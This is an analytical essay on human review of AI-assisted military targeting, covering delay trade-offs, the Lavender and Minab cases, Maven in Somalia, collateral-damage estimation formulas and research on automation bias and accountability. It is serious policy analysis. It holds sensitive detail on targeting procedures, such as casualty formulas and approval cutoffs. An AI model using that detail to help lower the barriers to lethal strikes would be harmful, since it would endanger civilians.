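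| Kind of strike | Usual time to decide | What a delay risks | Where an extra check could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a fixed site | Weeks or months | Usually little | At any stage, including just before launch |
| Dynamic targeting | Often minutes | The target moves, hides or fires | During the search, or as one short question before approval |
| Missile defence | Seconds | The missile hits the people below | Beforehand, in displays, rules and training |

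The Patriot crews of 2003, who had ten seconds to veto a launch, were in the last row. An extra question would not have saved the three airmen they shot down by mistake in a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, because the missile would have launched even if a crew member was still typing an answer when the ten seconds ran out.

Only earlier changes could have helped, such as a clearer display, a more reliable way to identify friendly aircraft, or practice at spotting the computer's mistakes. Commanders could also have changed the default so that the system held fire unless somebody approved the shot. The crew would have had no more time to think, but if they had run out of time, the system would not have fired on the aircraft. If the target had been a real missile, the same default could have let it kill the people it was aimed at. Which default is safer depends on how likely each mistake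 is, and commanders can weigh that before a shift begins.

### What 90 seconds do to a queue

Delays also add up when many targets need approval at once. Suppose that a headquarters receives 60 nominations an hour, and that each of its five reviewers takes four minutes over a nomination. (The numbers are invented.) Each reviewer can handle 15 an hour, so together they can handle 75:

load = 60 ÷ 75 = 80 per cent

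The headquarters then adds a question that takes 90 seconds to answer. Each review now takes five and a half minutes, and the five reviewers can handle only 5 × 60 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 54.5 nominations an hour:

load = 60 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 110 per cent

Every hour, about five more nominations arrive than the reviewers can handle. The backlog reaches about 65 after 12 hours and 130 after a day, and it keeps growing as long as nominations arrive at that rate. Because of a 90-second question, a target nominated at the end of the first day would wait almost two and a half hours.

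Even a shorter question, taking 30 seconds, could delay the average decision by about five minutes. The reviewers could just keep up, at a load of 90 per cent. But if nominations arrived at random and review times varied widely, the average wait before a review would rise from about two minutes to about seven, according to queueing theory.

A headquarters can avoid this by adding staff. With seven reviewers instead of five, the load would be 79 per cent even with the 90-second question. If it adds the question but no staff, the reviewers will probably find their own ways to keep up. In their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, describe how overloaded officers might approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without proper scrutiny, or change the software's settings so that it shows less information or sends them fewer decisions.

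In the example, reviewers could get back to four minutes per nomination by cutting everything except the new question to two and a half minutes, but that would leave less time for the review the question was meant to improve.

### When is a delay worth it?

A delay is worth having if:

fall in the chance of a wrongful strike × harm of a wrongful strike > chance of losing a valid target × value of striking it

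Suppose a check cuts wrongful strikes from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the target is a building, the delay might lose it only once in 1,000 times, so the check is worthwhile if the harm of a wrongful strike is more than a tenth of the value of a valid one. For a vehicle that escapes during the delay 5 times in 100, the harm has to be more than 5 times the value. For a launcher that escapes half the time, the harm has to be more than 50 times the value.

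The chance of losing a target has to include the targets further back in the queue, which also wait longer. The value of a strike includes the lives it saves, which might be civilian if a launcher is aimed at a town. Few commanders would put numbers on any of this, but a commander who sets a time limit for reviews is making the same comparison implicitly.

A pause that doesn't reduce wrongful strikes is never worth taking, however short. The formula also can't justify striking a place that officers know is a school, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians. It only helps officers decide how long to keep checking when nobody is sure.

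### The military case for speed

Delay can cause wrongful strikes as well as missed targets. Hill and Gerras expect a major war to involve huge numbers of sensors and unmanned weapons whose actions depend on one another. One late decision then holds up others, which have to be made on older information. A late approval may send a missile to a road after the targeted launcher has left and a family has arrived.

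An enemy that doesn't pause can also shoot first. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If that is true, some of his troops are alive because of that speed, and a rule that slowed the decisions would lead to deaths that nobody could identify or count.

Hill and Gerras argue that human approval may already be an illusion. If overloaded officers approve recommendations without examining them, their approval adds delay and protects nobody. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person assisted by ordinary software. They say they take no pleasure in this conclusion, and they offer no test of it.

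These arguments are convincing for incoming missiles and mobile launchers, but much less so for buildings. Speed matters on the first night of a war, when a force wants to hit many places before the enemy can react, but planners can check most of those targets before the war starts.

Later in a campaign, the value of speed depends on whether any targets remain. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told Washington the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, believes leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A force that had mostly run out of targets within five months could probably have taken another hour over many of the buildings it targeted.

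Ukraine's experience also suggests that armies under great pressure can leave the final strike decision to a person. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that every Ukrainian drone company she spoke to does this. One director, Ihor Matviyuk, told her the purpose was to protect civilians. He also said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. But he wants to automate more of the operator's job, and he thinks autonomy works well in large offensives against targets in the open.

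### Lavender's 20-second checks

Israel has reportedly used an AI-enabled system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza. Hill and Gerras quote an intelligence officer who complained that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. A second user reported spending 20 seconds on each target, checking dozens a day, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

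A list of 36,000 targets would put any reviewer under pressure. Five reviewers dividing the list and working around the clock would need 20 days to spend four minutes on each target, or 40 hours to spend 20 seconds on each.

But the second user does not seem to have needed to hurry so much to get through the daily total. Checking sixty targets takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each and four hours at four minutes each, which would fit into a working day unless the officer had many other duties. The officer may have hurried partly because the check had come to seem pointless. If so, more time would not help much, because someone who believes that checking adds nothing could spend the extra minutes on something else.

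Software may also change how reviewers see the people on the list. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision makers judged job applicants to be more robotic and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. No known study has repeated this with targets, but if the effect carries over, a slower review would not necessarily remove it.

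The Lavender evidence is a few people's accounts of their own work. It supports the claim that some officers checked targets in seconds, but it does not establish how common this was or how many mistakes a longer check would have caught.

### What is known about Minab

Critics of fast targeting most often cite the Minab school strike, which happened on the first day of the Iran war. American forces hit about 42 targets an hour that day, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the day's total as ten times what staff could process before Maven.

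Some facts are well supported. At least one Tomahawk missile hit the school, which stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, which shows that the building was inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175.

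According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the United States has still not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In July, 25 US senators (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that Cooper's investigators had reportedly submitted their findings in April. The Pentagon had still not released them by late November.

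AI's role is much less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. In March, Semafor's sources had blamed people instead. Both could be right, because software that relies on a database will recommend a school if the database lists it as a military base. David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his opinion that a person made the final decision. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources listed too much reliance on AI among several causes, alongside outdated imagery and staff cuts, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes.

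No public account says how long anyone spent reviewing this target, so we don't know whether haste caused the children's deaths. But a delay would have carried almost no risk of losing the target, because the building had stood there for years. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Even a day's delay would have been worthwhile if somebody had used it to look at new pictures.

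Extra time alone might not have been enough. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times after the analyst's 2019 note without updating the targeting database. A delay is useful only if staff use it to get new information, such as a recent image or the results of a search for the school's name.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it amplifies such failures. The two views are compatible. If one target in 1,000 is really a school that nobody has recorded, a force that strikes 100 targets a day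 will hit such a school about once every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about one a day, even if its software makes no mistakes of its own.

### Maven in Somalia

A single disaster can't show whether faster, AI-assisted targeting generally harms more civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for a pattern in Somalia, using records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. Maven's image-recognition software reached an airbase there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures.

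| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. With only 64 strikes in the first period, the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance.

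Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. That change alone might explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare assisted strikes with unassisted ones. He rightly claims only that there is no evidence that Maven *reduced* harm. The study doesn't support promises that AI targeting will spare civilians, but it also doesn't show that AI killed more of them.

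An attack in Syria better illustrates how speed can go wrong. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Survivors said the men inside were labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If the survivors are right, the software found the vehicle faster than people could, but finding it sooner did not help the commander work out who was inside.

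### More friction for riskier strikes

If delay does little harm with some targets and great harm with others, a headquarters could reserve it for the strikes that need it most. In the queue example, suppose only 12 of the 60 nominations each hour get the 90-second question. The average review then takes 4.3 minutes and the load falls from 110 per cent to 86, so the same five reviewers can keep up.

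In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University propose a command system along these lines. They argue that friction used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI has removed much of it. Their system would have checkpoints where a person must step in whenever events cross a defined "escalation threshold", and it would keep a log of decisions that auditors could inspect. Commanders would adjust how much the machine does alone. Riskier missions would get deeper human involvement, and urgent ones could have more autonomy, with safeguards.

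The principle is sensible, but Annett and Giordano do not define the thresholds or report a test. Their rule also conflicts with itself when a strike is both risky and urgent, such as one on a launcher parked beside a school. An officer would then have to weigh the harm of a wrongful strike against the value of a valid one, and no one can design a checkpoint that settles that choice in advance for every case.

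The data behind the risk rating also matters. If the rating had relied on the database's description of the Minab site, it would have classed the strike as low risk and let it through quickly. A threshold based on the age of the newest image, or on signs of civilian life nearby, would have been more likely to delay it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features like these in AI tools, so they don't get them.

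Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary. The software can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, but it still can't correct the authoritative databases. Staff also have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes are probably the closest any working targeting system has come to risk-scaled friction, but nobody has published results.

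Commanders could pause a whole campaign instead of slowing each strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), by Brian Hudson, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would cause no delay until that harm occurred, so it would suit a force that has to strike quickly. But an enemy could use the pause to move its weapons, or invent an atrocity to trigger one. The rule would therefore need investigators who can quickly establish what happened.

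### What the rules require in late 2026

American policy sets no minimum time for a review. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires the weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter rules, objects that the phrase is vague, that the directive allows waivers, and that the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. The group wrote in April that no US law restricted the use of AI-enabled autonomous weapons without human oversight.

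The directive's vagueness has a practical advantage, since a rule requiring four minutes per target would be useless to a Patriot crew. But the directive is mainly about weapons, and Maven is a decision-support system. An officer who approves Maven's recommendation after 20 seconds has made the formal decision, and the directive's phrase doesn't settle whether 20 seconds is enough.

A bipartisan U.S. House bill from July, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would set firmer rules. It would require a person to oversee or approve any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. For five years, commanders would also have to verify the system's targets with a second source, which Axios describes as non-AI. At Minab, this would have helped only if the second source had been more recent than the first. People had compiled the outdated record, so checking the software's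 output against it would have confirmed the mistake.

Among the Senate bills that Just Security reviews, Kirsten Gillibrand's would scale friction to risk by sending uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. A bill from Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the people who use it, including whether they keep their skills. Just Security mainly criticizes the bills for not specifying how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised a similar concern, that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

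The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have produced no binding rule on human judgement. In 2019 participating states endorsed a principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but it is not a treaty obligation. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. They also concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so even a treaty might not cover software that recommends a target for an officer to approve.

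## Does showing the likely human consequences change decisions?

A reviewer could use extra time to learn who a strike is likely to hurt. American forces already give commanders some of this information in a collateral damage estimate, which can represent the people near a target as a number of expected casualties.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how analysts estimate collateral damage, using five levels of analysis. The military has since issued newer editions, so some details may have changed, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same five levels. The course lasts five days, and NATO and several allied countries also use its material.

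### How analysts make the estimate

Analysts first check that somebody has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. They note whether civilians also use the target. Then they draw a boundary around it at the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon could cause unacceptable harm. At Level 1 this radius is large enough for almost any conventional American weapon. If they find no civilians, civilian buildings or protected sites inside it, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. Otherwise it is "high" and they go on to the next level.

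Levels 2 to 4 shrink the radius by restricting the attack. Level 2 covers guided weapons in general, and Level 3 covers a particular weapon. Level 4 usually requires a delayed fuse, so that the bomb explodes inside the target or underground. The Level 4 radius also depends on how well nearby buildings withstand a blast. Each restriction protects civilians but can make the mission riskier or less likely to succeed.

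Level 5 estimates casualties. Analysts need it when they can't get civilians out of the radius by other means, when civilians also use the target, or when the enemy may be using people as human shields. For each affected building they calculate:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table of typical densities for places such as homes, schools and shops, by day, by night and during special events. Analysts can replace these figures if they have better intelligence. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

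Suppose a warehouse stands near a block of flats and a school, and both reach only into the outer half. (The sizes and densities are invented.)

| | Flats | School |
|---|---|---|
| Total floor area (square feet) | 7,200 | 5,000 |
| Share inside the radius | 50% | 20% |
| Affected floor area (square feet) | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| People per 1,000 square feet, day / night | 2 / 5 | 30 / 0 |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
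| Estimated casualties, day / night | 1.8 / 4.5 | 7.5 / 0 |

Analysts add up the casualty estimates for the buildings and round up, which gives 10 casualties by day and 5 at night. Under the 2015 rules, they then compared these totals with a cutoff in the rules of engagement. If the cutoff was 5, the result would be "5 Low", with the restriction "night attack only". If every total exceeded the cutoff, the result would be "5 High", and the strike would need approval from the defence secretary or the president unless they had delegated that authority.

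Suppose one corner of the flats turns out to be a few feet closer, just inside the inner half of the radius. The factor for that building rises from 0.25 to 1, which raises the totals to 15 by day and 18 at night. The decision now goes to the defence secretary, although nothing has changed for the residents.

The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, so a different threshold may now determine who has to approve a strike.

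### What the commander sees and what the number leaves out

The commander receives a short summary of the level reached, whether the result is low or high, the type of weapon and any restrictions. The summary includes a casualty figure only if the analysis reached Level 5. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require analysts to explain their assumptions and uncertainties, either aloud or on an annotated picture of the site, and warn against presenting the figure as a precise "casualty count".

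People closer to the weapon may have less information about the likely harm. In dynamic targeting, the aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a quick "field" estimate of collateral damage and usually pass it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded method that can increase risk. They require no estimate for aircraft guns and similar direct-fire weapons of up to 105 millimetres.

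The calculation excludes passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, although analysts should plan for crowds they can foresee, such as those at a parade. It assumes that the weapon works properly and excludes secondary explosions, such as those caused when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. Specialists estimate the casualties from floods and toxic clouds separately. If a strike cuts a power line, analysts record a risk to protected infrastructure, but the formula doesn't count patients who later die because a hospital has lost power.

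"Low" still includes some risk of harm. At the first three levels, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

The most dangerous omission is of civilians inside a misidentified target. Analysts count civilians near a military target, but count those inside only if they know that civilians use it. If they mistake a school for a military building, they leave out the children inside. The Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentifying the target. At Minab, an analyst who trusted the outdated record could have followed every step of the calculation correctly and counted none of the victims.

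As a safeguard, the 2015 rules required analysts to tell the commander about the additional risk if they had no image less than 90 days old. For a target like Minab, that warning would be more useful than a better casualty formula.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, discusses drone swarms mainly in disaster relief and argues that the choice of what to display shapes what operators can notice and care about. Needs that are hard to measure may then drop out of the response. His review does not test this, but the casualty formula is a clear example. Analysts can measure a building, so the formula counts its residents, but it omits a family driving past because analysts can't predict when the car will come.

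### When nobody knows who the bystander is

Video can show a person near a target without showing who they are. *What I don’t know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,204 members of the public on how people handle this uncertainty.

In the first, 464 Americans read about a US pilot who could fire at a farmhouse in Iraq. The missile would kill both an Islamic State fighter known for making chemical weapons and a second person inside. The researchers varied the description of the second person across seven versions, four of which are in the table.

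| Second person in the farmhouse | Participants who said the pilot should fire |
|---|---|
| Islamic State soldier | 77.9% |
| Unidentified person | 58.5% |
| Civilian farmer who profits from the war | 31.8% |
| Innocent civilian farmer | 24.2% |

More than twice as many people endorsed the strike when the bystander was unidentified as when they knew he was an innocent civilian. They also rated the unidentified bystander as more deserving of death than anyone except the soldier.

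The pattern was similar in 2020, when 18 of 37 people who read about an unidentified bystander endorsed the strike. Five of the 18 explained that he was probably with Islamic State. In another group of 93, 61 per cent thought he was a member, and their average estimate of the likelihood was about 58 per cent.

These answers may be more consistent than they look. If there is a 58 per cent chance that the bystander is a soldier and a 42 per cent chance that he is an innocent farmer, and people weigh the two possibilities accordingly, the expected support for the strike is:

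0.58 × 77.9 + 0.42 × 24.2 ≈ 55 per cent

That is close to the 58.5 per cent who endorsed it. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different groups of people, but it suggests that the main problem was the assumption that a stranger near a fighter is probably a fighter too. Participants had no direct evidence for this, though the stranger's presence in the same house might seem like a clue. In a supplementary study, Danielson and colleagues varied the bystander's distance from the fighter, but this made no difference.

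In the second experiment, participants were told the chance that the bystander belonged to Islamic State. Support for the strike rose with that chance, and was about 40 per cent when the chance was even. Support was higher in the earlier tests, which did not state the odds. This is weak evidence that stating the odds makes people more cautious, because each group had only about 27 people and the fighter was now a leader instead of a weapons maker.

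In the third experiment, Americans judged a war between two invented countries much as they judged the real one, so national loyalty probably doesn't explain the result. In the fourth, participants were far less willing to kill a reporter who only reported on Islamic State than one who supported it, but whether the reporter was Iraqi or Swedish made no difference. People who believed in "total war", in which civilians are legitimate targets, endorsed more strikes of every kind.

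The fifth experiment limits the main finding. Among 297 people in Britain, 32.5 per cent endorsed a strike that would kill an unidentified bystander, not significantly more than endorsed a strike that would kill any of the identified civilians. Only 37 per cent of those asked thought the bystander was a member of Islamic State. The British participants believed less in total war, which may explain the difference. A display that leaves people unidentified might therefore affect some operators much more than others.

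Military analysts are more cautious in one case, adding human shields to the casualty estimate when they don't know whether the shields are there willingly. A targeting screen could apply the same principle to anyone near a target, with a label such as "unidentified, counted as civilian". Nobody appears to have tested such a label, but it would at least address the assumption many Americans made in these experiments.

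### Faces, stories and numbers

An operator can know that somebody is a civilian without seeing their face. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (2023), from Iyad Rahwan's research group, reports experiments in which people behaved more selfishly towards someone whose face was blurred by a filter. The researchers attribute this to depersonalisation, which lets people act selfishly with less guilt.

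Drone video is often too coarse to show a face, so it might have a similar effect. But the researchers also see a benefit in blurring a person's face. It may make it easier to favour the public's interests over that person's, and some people might use it to stay impartial. A clear face could therefore encourage mercy towards the person on screen at the expense of people who aren't shown.

The blurring experiments tested selfishness, but most operators gain nothing personally from a strike. Research on the identifiable victim effect is more relevant. It suggests that people respond more strongly to one particular person or family than to a statistic, and that pictures strengthen this response. Johns and Davies tested related ideas in four survey experiments, reported in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*. They ran two in both the United States and Britain and two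 in Britain alone, with roughly 2,000 people or more in each survey.

One experiment described a possible air strike on Iran's nuclear programme that would kill between 50 and 50,000 civilians. Support for the strike fell as the number rose. Calling the victims "ordinary Iranians" rather than "civilian casualties" made no significant difference overall, and in Britain two descriptions that stressed their innocence made no significant difference either. In another experiment, the effect of the death toll did not depend on whether the country was mainly Muslim or Christian.

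Johns and Davies then gave British participants something more vivid, a newspaper story about an air strike that had killed 10 or 100 civilians. The story briefly described one of the dead, either a 35-year-old man, a 35-year-old woman or a two-year-old child. Some participants also saw a photograph of the victim, either healthy before the attack or lying injured.

| What the researchers changed | Was the strike justifiable? | Did the strike make participants uncomfortable? |
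|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths instead of 10 | Significantly less | No significant difference |
| Woman instead of man | No significant difference | Significantly more |
| Child instead of man | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Photograph of the victim healthy, instead of no photograph | No significant difference | Significantly less |
| Photograph of the victim injured, instead of no photograph | No significant difference | No significant difference |

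The number of deaths changed people's judgement, while details about the victim changed only their feelings, and not always in the expected direction. This counts against relying on a photograph to prevent an unjustified strike. But every version of the story described a particular victim, so the experiment tested only whether a photograph or a different kind of victim had any further effect, not whether people respond differently to an identified victim than to a statistic.

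Research on messages about immigrants shows a similar gap between sympathy and policy views. *Replication of Changing Hearts and Minds?* (Prochazka, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed two large American experiments by Gubler and colleagues. In one, white residents of a conservative state watched a documentary clip that humanised a Latino immigrant family, and Gubler's team found no discernible effect on support for policies that would harm immigrants. The effect in the second experiment was very small.

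The reanalysis suggests that the clip improved attitudes by increasing empathy but worsened them in some other way, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. Prochazka and colleagues also found that viewers who already disliked immigrants responded with only slightly less empathy than others, a much smaller difference than the original team had described. The experiments were not about the use of force, but they give reason not to assume that an operator who feels more empathy for civilians will make different decisions.

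### Would operators react like the public?

All of these experiments tested members of the public, who answered questions about somebody else's decision or played games with low stakes. Operators have training, legal duties and colleagues who may be in danger. Danielson and colleagues think military decision makers could be more or less willing to strike than their participants. They cite research in which trained police officers showed less racial bias than civilians when deciding whether to shoot. But they found some evidence that people with military ties were more willing to fire on an unidentified bystander.

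Numbers may also affect professionals differently. In the last of the British experiments, support for a military intervention began to fall only when the estimate exceeded about 100 civilian deaths. If operators felt the same way, a screen that predicted 8 casualties instead of 5 would hardly affect them. Under the 2015 rules, though, that difference could send the decision to the defence secretary, so the estimate could change what the military does even if it changed nobody's feelings.

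The nearest military evidence is the pilot study by Salatino's team. Cadets felt less responsible when the software showed them a scale of the risk to allied troops, and they did not make better decisions. Perhaps they felt the software had already weighed some of the considerations for them.

The scale measured danger to allies, and the cadets might respond differently to a scale of danger to civilians. The pilot study still gives reason to doubt that showing operators the consequences will make them feel more responsible. None of the experiments above gave serving operators a display of likely civilian harm and measured their decisions, so the case for any particular design rests on weaker evidence.

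### What a better display could add

| Addition | What the operator would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A range instead of one figure | How far the estimate could be wrong | Commanders need a rule for which end of the range counts |
| No-strike sites on the map | Which protected places are nearby | It can't show a school that nobody has recorded |
| Live occupancy | Whether people appear to be there now | Cameras may miss people indoors, and the count soon goes out of date |
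| A label for unidentified people | That nobody has established who they are | Treating them all as civilians could protect some fighters |
| Images of people | That particular people would be hurt | They may change feelings without changing judgement |
| Names | Who those people are | Staff will seldom know them in time |

The first four additions give operators information that could change a sound decision. Live occupancy is probably the most useful for a building, because the population table only describes a typical night. A strike might be acceptable if a block of flats turns out to be empty, but an unexpected wedding would be a reason to wait.

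Images can also supply information, for example by showing that the people in a courtyard are children. A portrait of someone who lives nearby supplies much less information. It may remind the operator that the casualties are people, which has value if respect for the dead matters in itself, but the newspaper experiment gives little reason to think it would change the decision.

Giving a range of casualties avoids the false precision of a single figure. An average of 5 casualties could describe a strike that will almost certainly hurt five people, or one with a 1 in 10 chance of hurting 50. A commander who sees only the average can't tell which, but might reasonably treat the two very differently, perhaps by delaying the second strike until somebody can rule out the worst outcome.

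A range also makes the approval rule harder to write. If a strike could cause 0 to 12 casualties and the threshold is 5, commanders could compare the threshold with the middle of the range or the top. Using the top would protect more civilians but send more decisions to senior officers and lengthen their queue. Analysts would also need to know how uncertain their figures are, or the range would be as misleading as the single number. Defense Daily reports an argument for recalibrating the American method if it regularly overstates or understates civilian casualties. If it overstates them, correcting it would give commanders more freedom to strike.

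### Can an estimate make a strike easier to approve?

A commander who reads "5 Low" may feel that the moral question is settled. In the warehouse example, analysts expect the strike labeled "low" to hurt five people. "Low" mainly means that the strike doesn't need approval from higher up, so "within your authority" would be more accurate. Under the 2015 method, a low result supports an attack, but the Joint Chiefs say that commanders should not use the method as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. They add, however, that the estimate is only one input and that the legal limits on civilian harm still apply.

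The cutoff could have the same effect. A limit of five casualties, meant as a warning, may become an allowance, so that commanders stop trying to reduce expected casualties once the number is down to five. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended cutoffs in Defense Daily as a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which casualties are acceptable. Both effects are plausible, since a cutoff forces that conversation when officers write the rules but may discourage it when they apply those rules to a particular strike.

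Pictures can also distort a commander's judgment, because the law requires weighing all the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. If the screen shows one child near a launcher, the commander may spare that child and leave the launcher to fire on a town whose children are not on the screen. Pictures of the launcher's earlier victims could instead make the commander too willing to strike. A fair display would give the same kind of information about everyone at risk, which is easier to do with numbers than with photographs.

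Operators may also get used to what the screen shows. In the phone app experiment, warnings that never changed lost much of their effect within three weeks. An operator in a large campaign could see dozens of casualty estimates a day. Headquarters could reserve the fuller display for strikes with a high or very uncertain estimate or an unidentified person nearby. That would also limit the distress of operators who don't get used to the pictures.

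## Does putting a name on a decision make people feel responsible for it?

Named sign-off requires an identifiable person to approve a strike, which establishes in advance whose decision it is. A display of the strike's probable effects doesn't do this. The person who signs is accountable because they can later be asked to explain the decision. It is less certain that they will also feel responsible, and most of the research on this was done with students or in offices.

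### Signing, logging and explaining

A signature, a log and a duty to explain often come as a package, though a military could adopt any of them alone.

An officer signs off on a strike by typing their name or entering a personal code, much as users of the responsibility advisor typed their names before a mission. This takes seconds, and an investigator can later tell who approved the strike, but not what that person had looked at or why they agreed.

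Software automatically logs who opened, changed and approved what. Operators don't have to do anything, so they may forget that the log exists.

An officer with a duty to explain expects to give someone reasons for a decision, perhaps a legal adviser at the end of the shift. This takes more time than signatures or logs, and psychologists have studied it far more.

### What a useful strike log would hold

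Annett and Giordano want command systems to keep "auditable decision logs" but do not list what the logs should contain. An investigator would need at least the following to reconstruct a decision.

| Entry | What an investigator could learn | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the screen, with the date of each image | Whether the pictures were recent and whether a warning appeared | Whether the officer took it in |
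| The software's recommendation | Whether the officer followed it | What the officer would have decided without it |
| Time spent on each item | Whether the review took 20 seconds or four minutes | Whether a quick decision was a careless one |
| Objections, and who raised them | Whether anyone doubted the target, and what happened next | Doubts that nobody voiced |
| The reason, in the officer's own words | What the officer claimed to believe at the time | Whether that was the real reason |

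Intelligence staff do most of the targeting work, so the log would have to start with their work. If it started at the final approval, it would leave out most of the people who shaped the decision.

Only the reason and the objections need typing, but at a busy headquarters even that could lengthen the queue. Objections are probably the most valuable entry and the easiest to suppress, so a junior analyst would need to be able to record one without the commander's permission, and the commander should not be able to delete it.

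### The flight simulator experiment

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on accountability and automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes in detail the simple flight simulator they used. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

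The NASA report also covers an earlier experiment without any accountability, which shows how large the problem was. Each student dealt with 100 events. On six of them the aid gave no alert, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students working without an aid. On another six the aid gave wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. The aid still helped overall, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 events and the others to 84.

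In the 2000 experiment, the team told some students that they would have to justify some aspect of their performance. Summarising the results in *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues write that automation bias fell when students had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Cummings adds that accountable students missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. Students who had to account only for their reaction times or joystick work did not show this improvement.

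A headquarters could easily choose the wrong thing to ask about. If commanders demand explanations only for slow approvals, officers will watch the clock.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots through simulated flights in a highly automated cockpit. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, checked it more often and made fewer errors.

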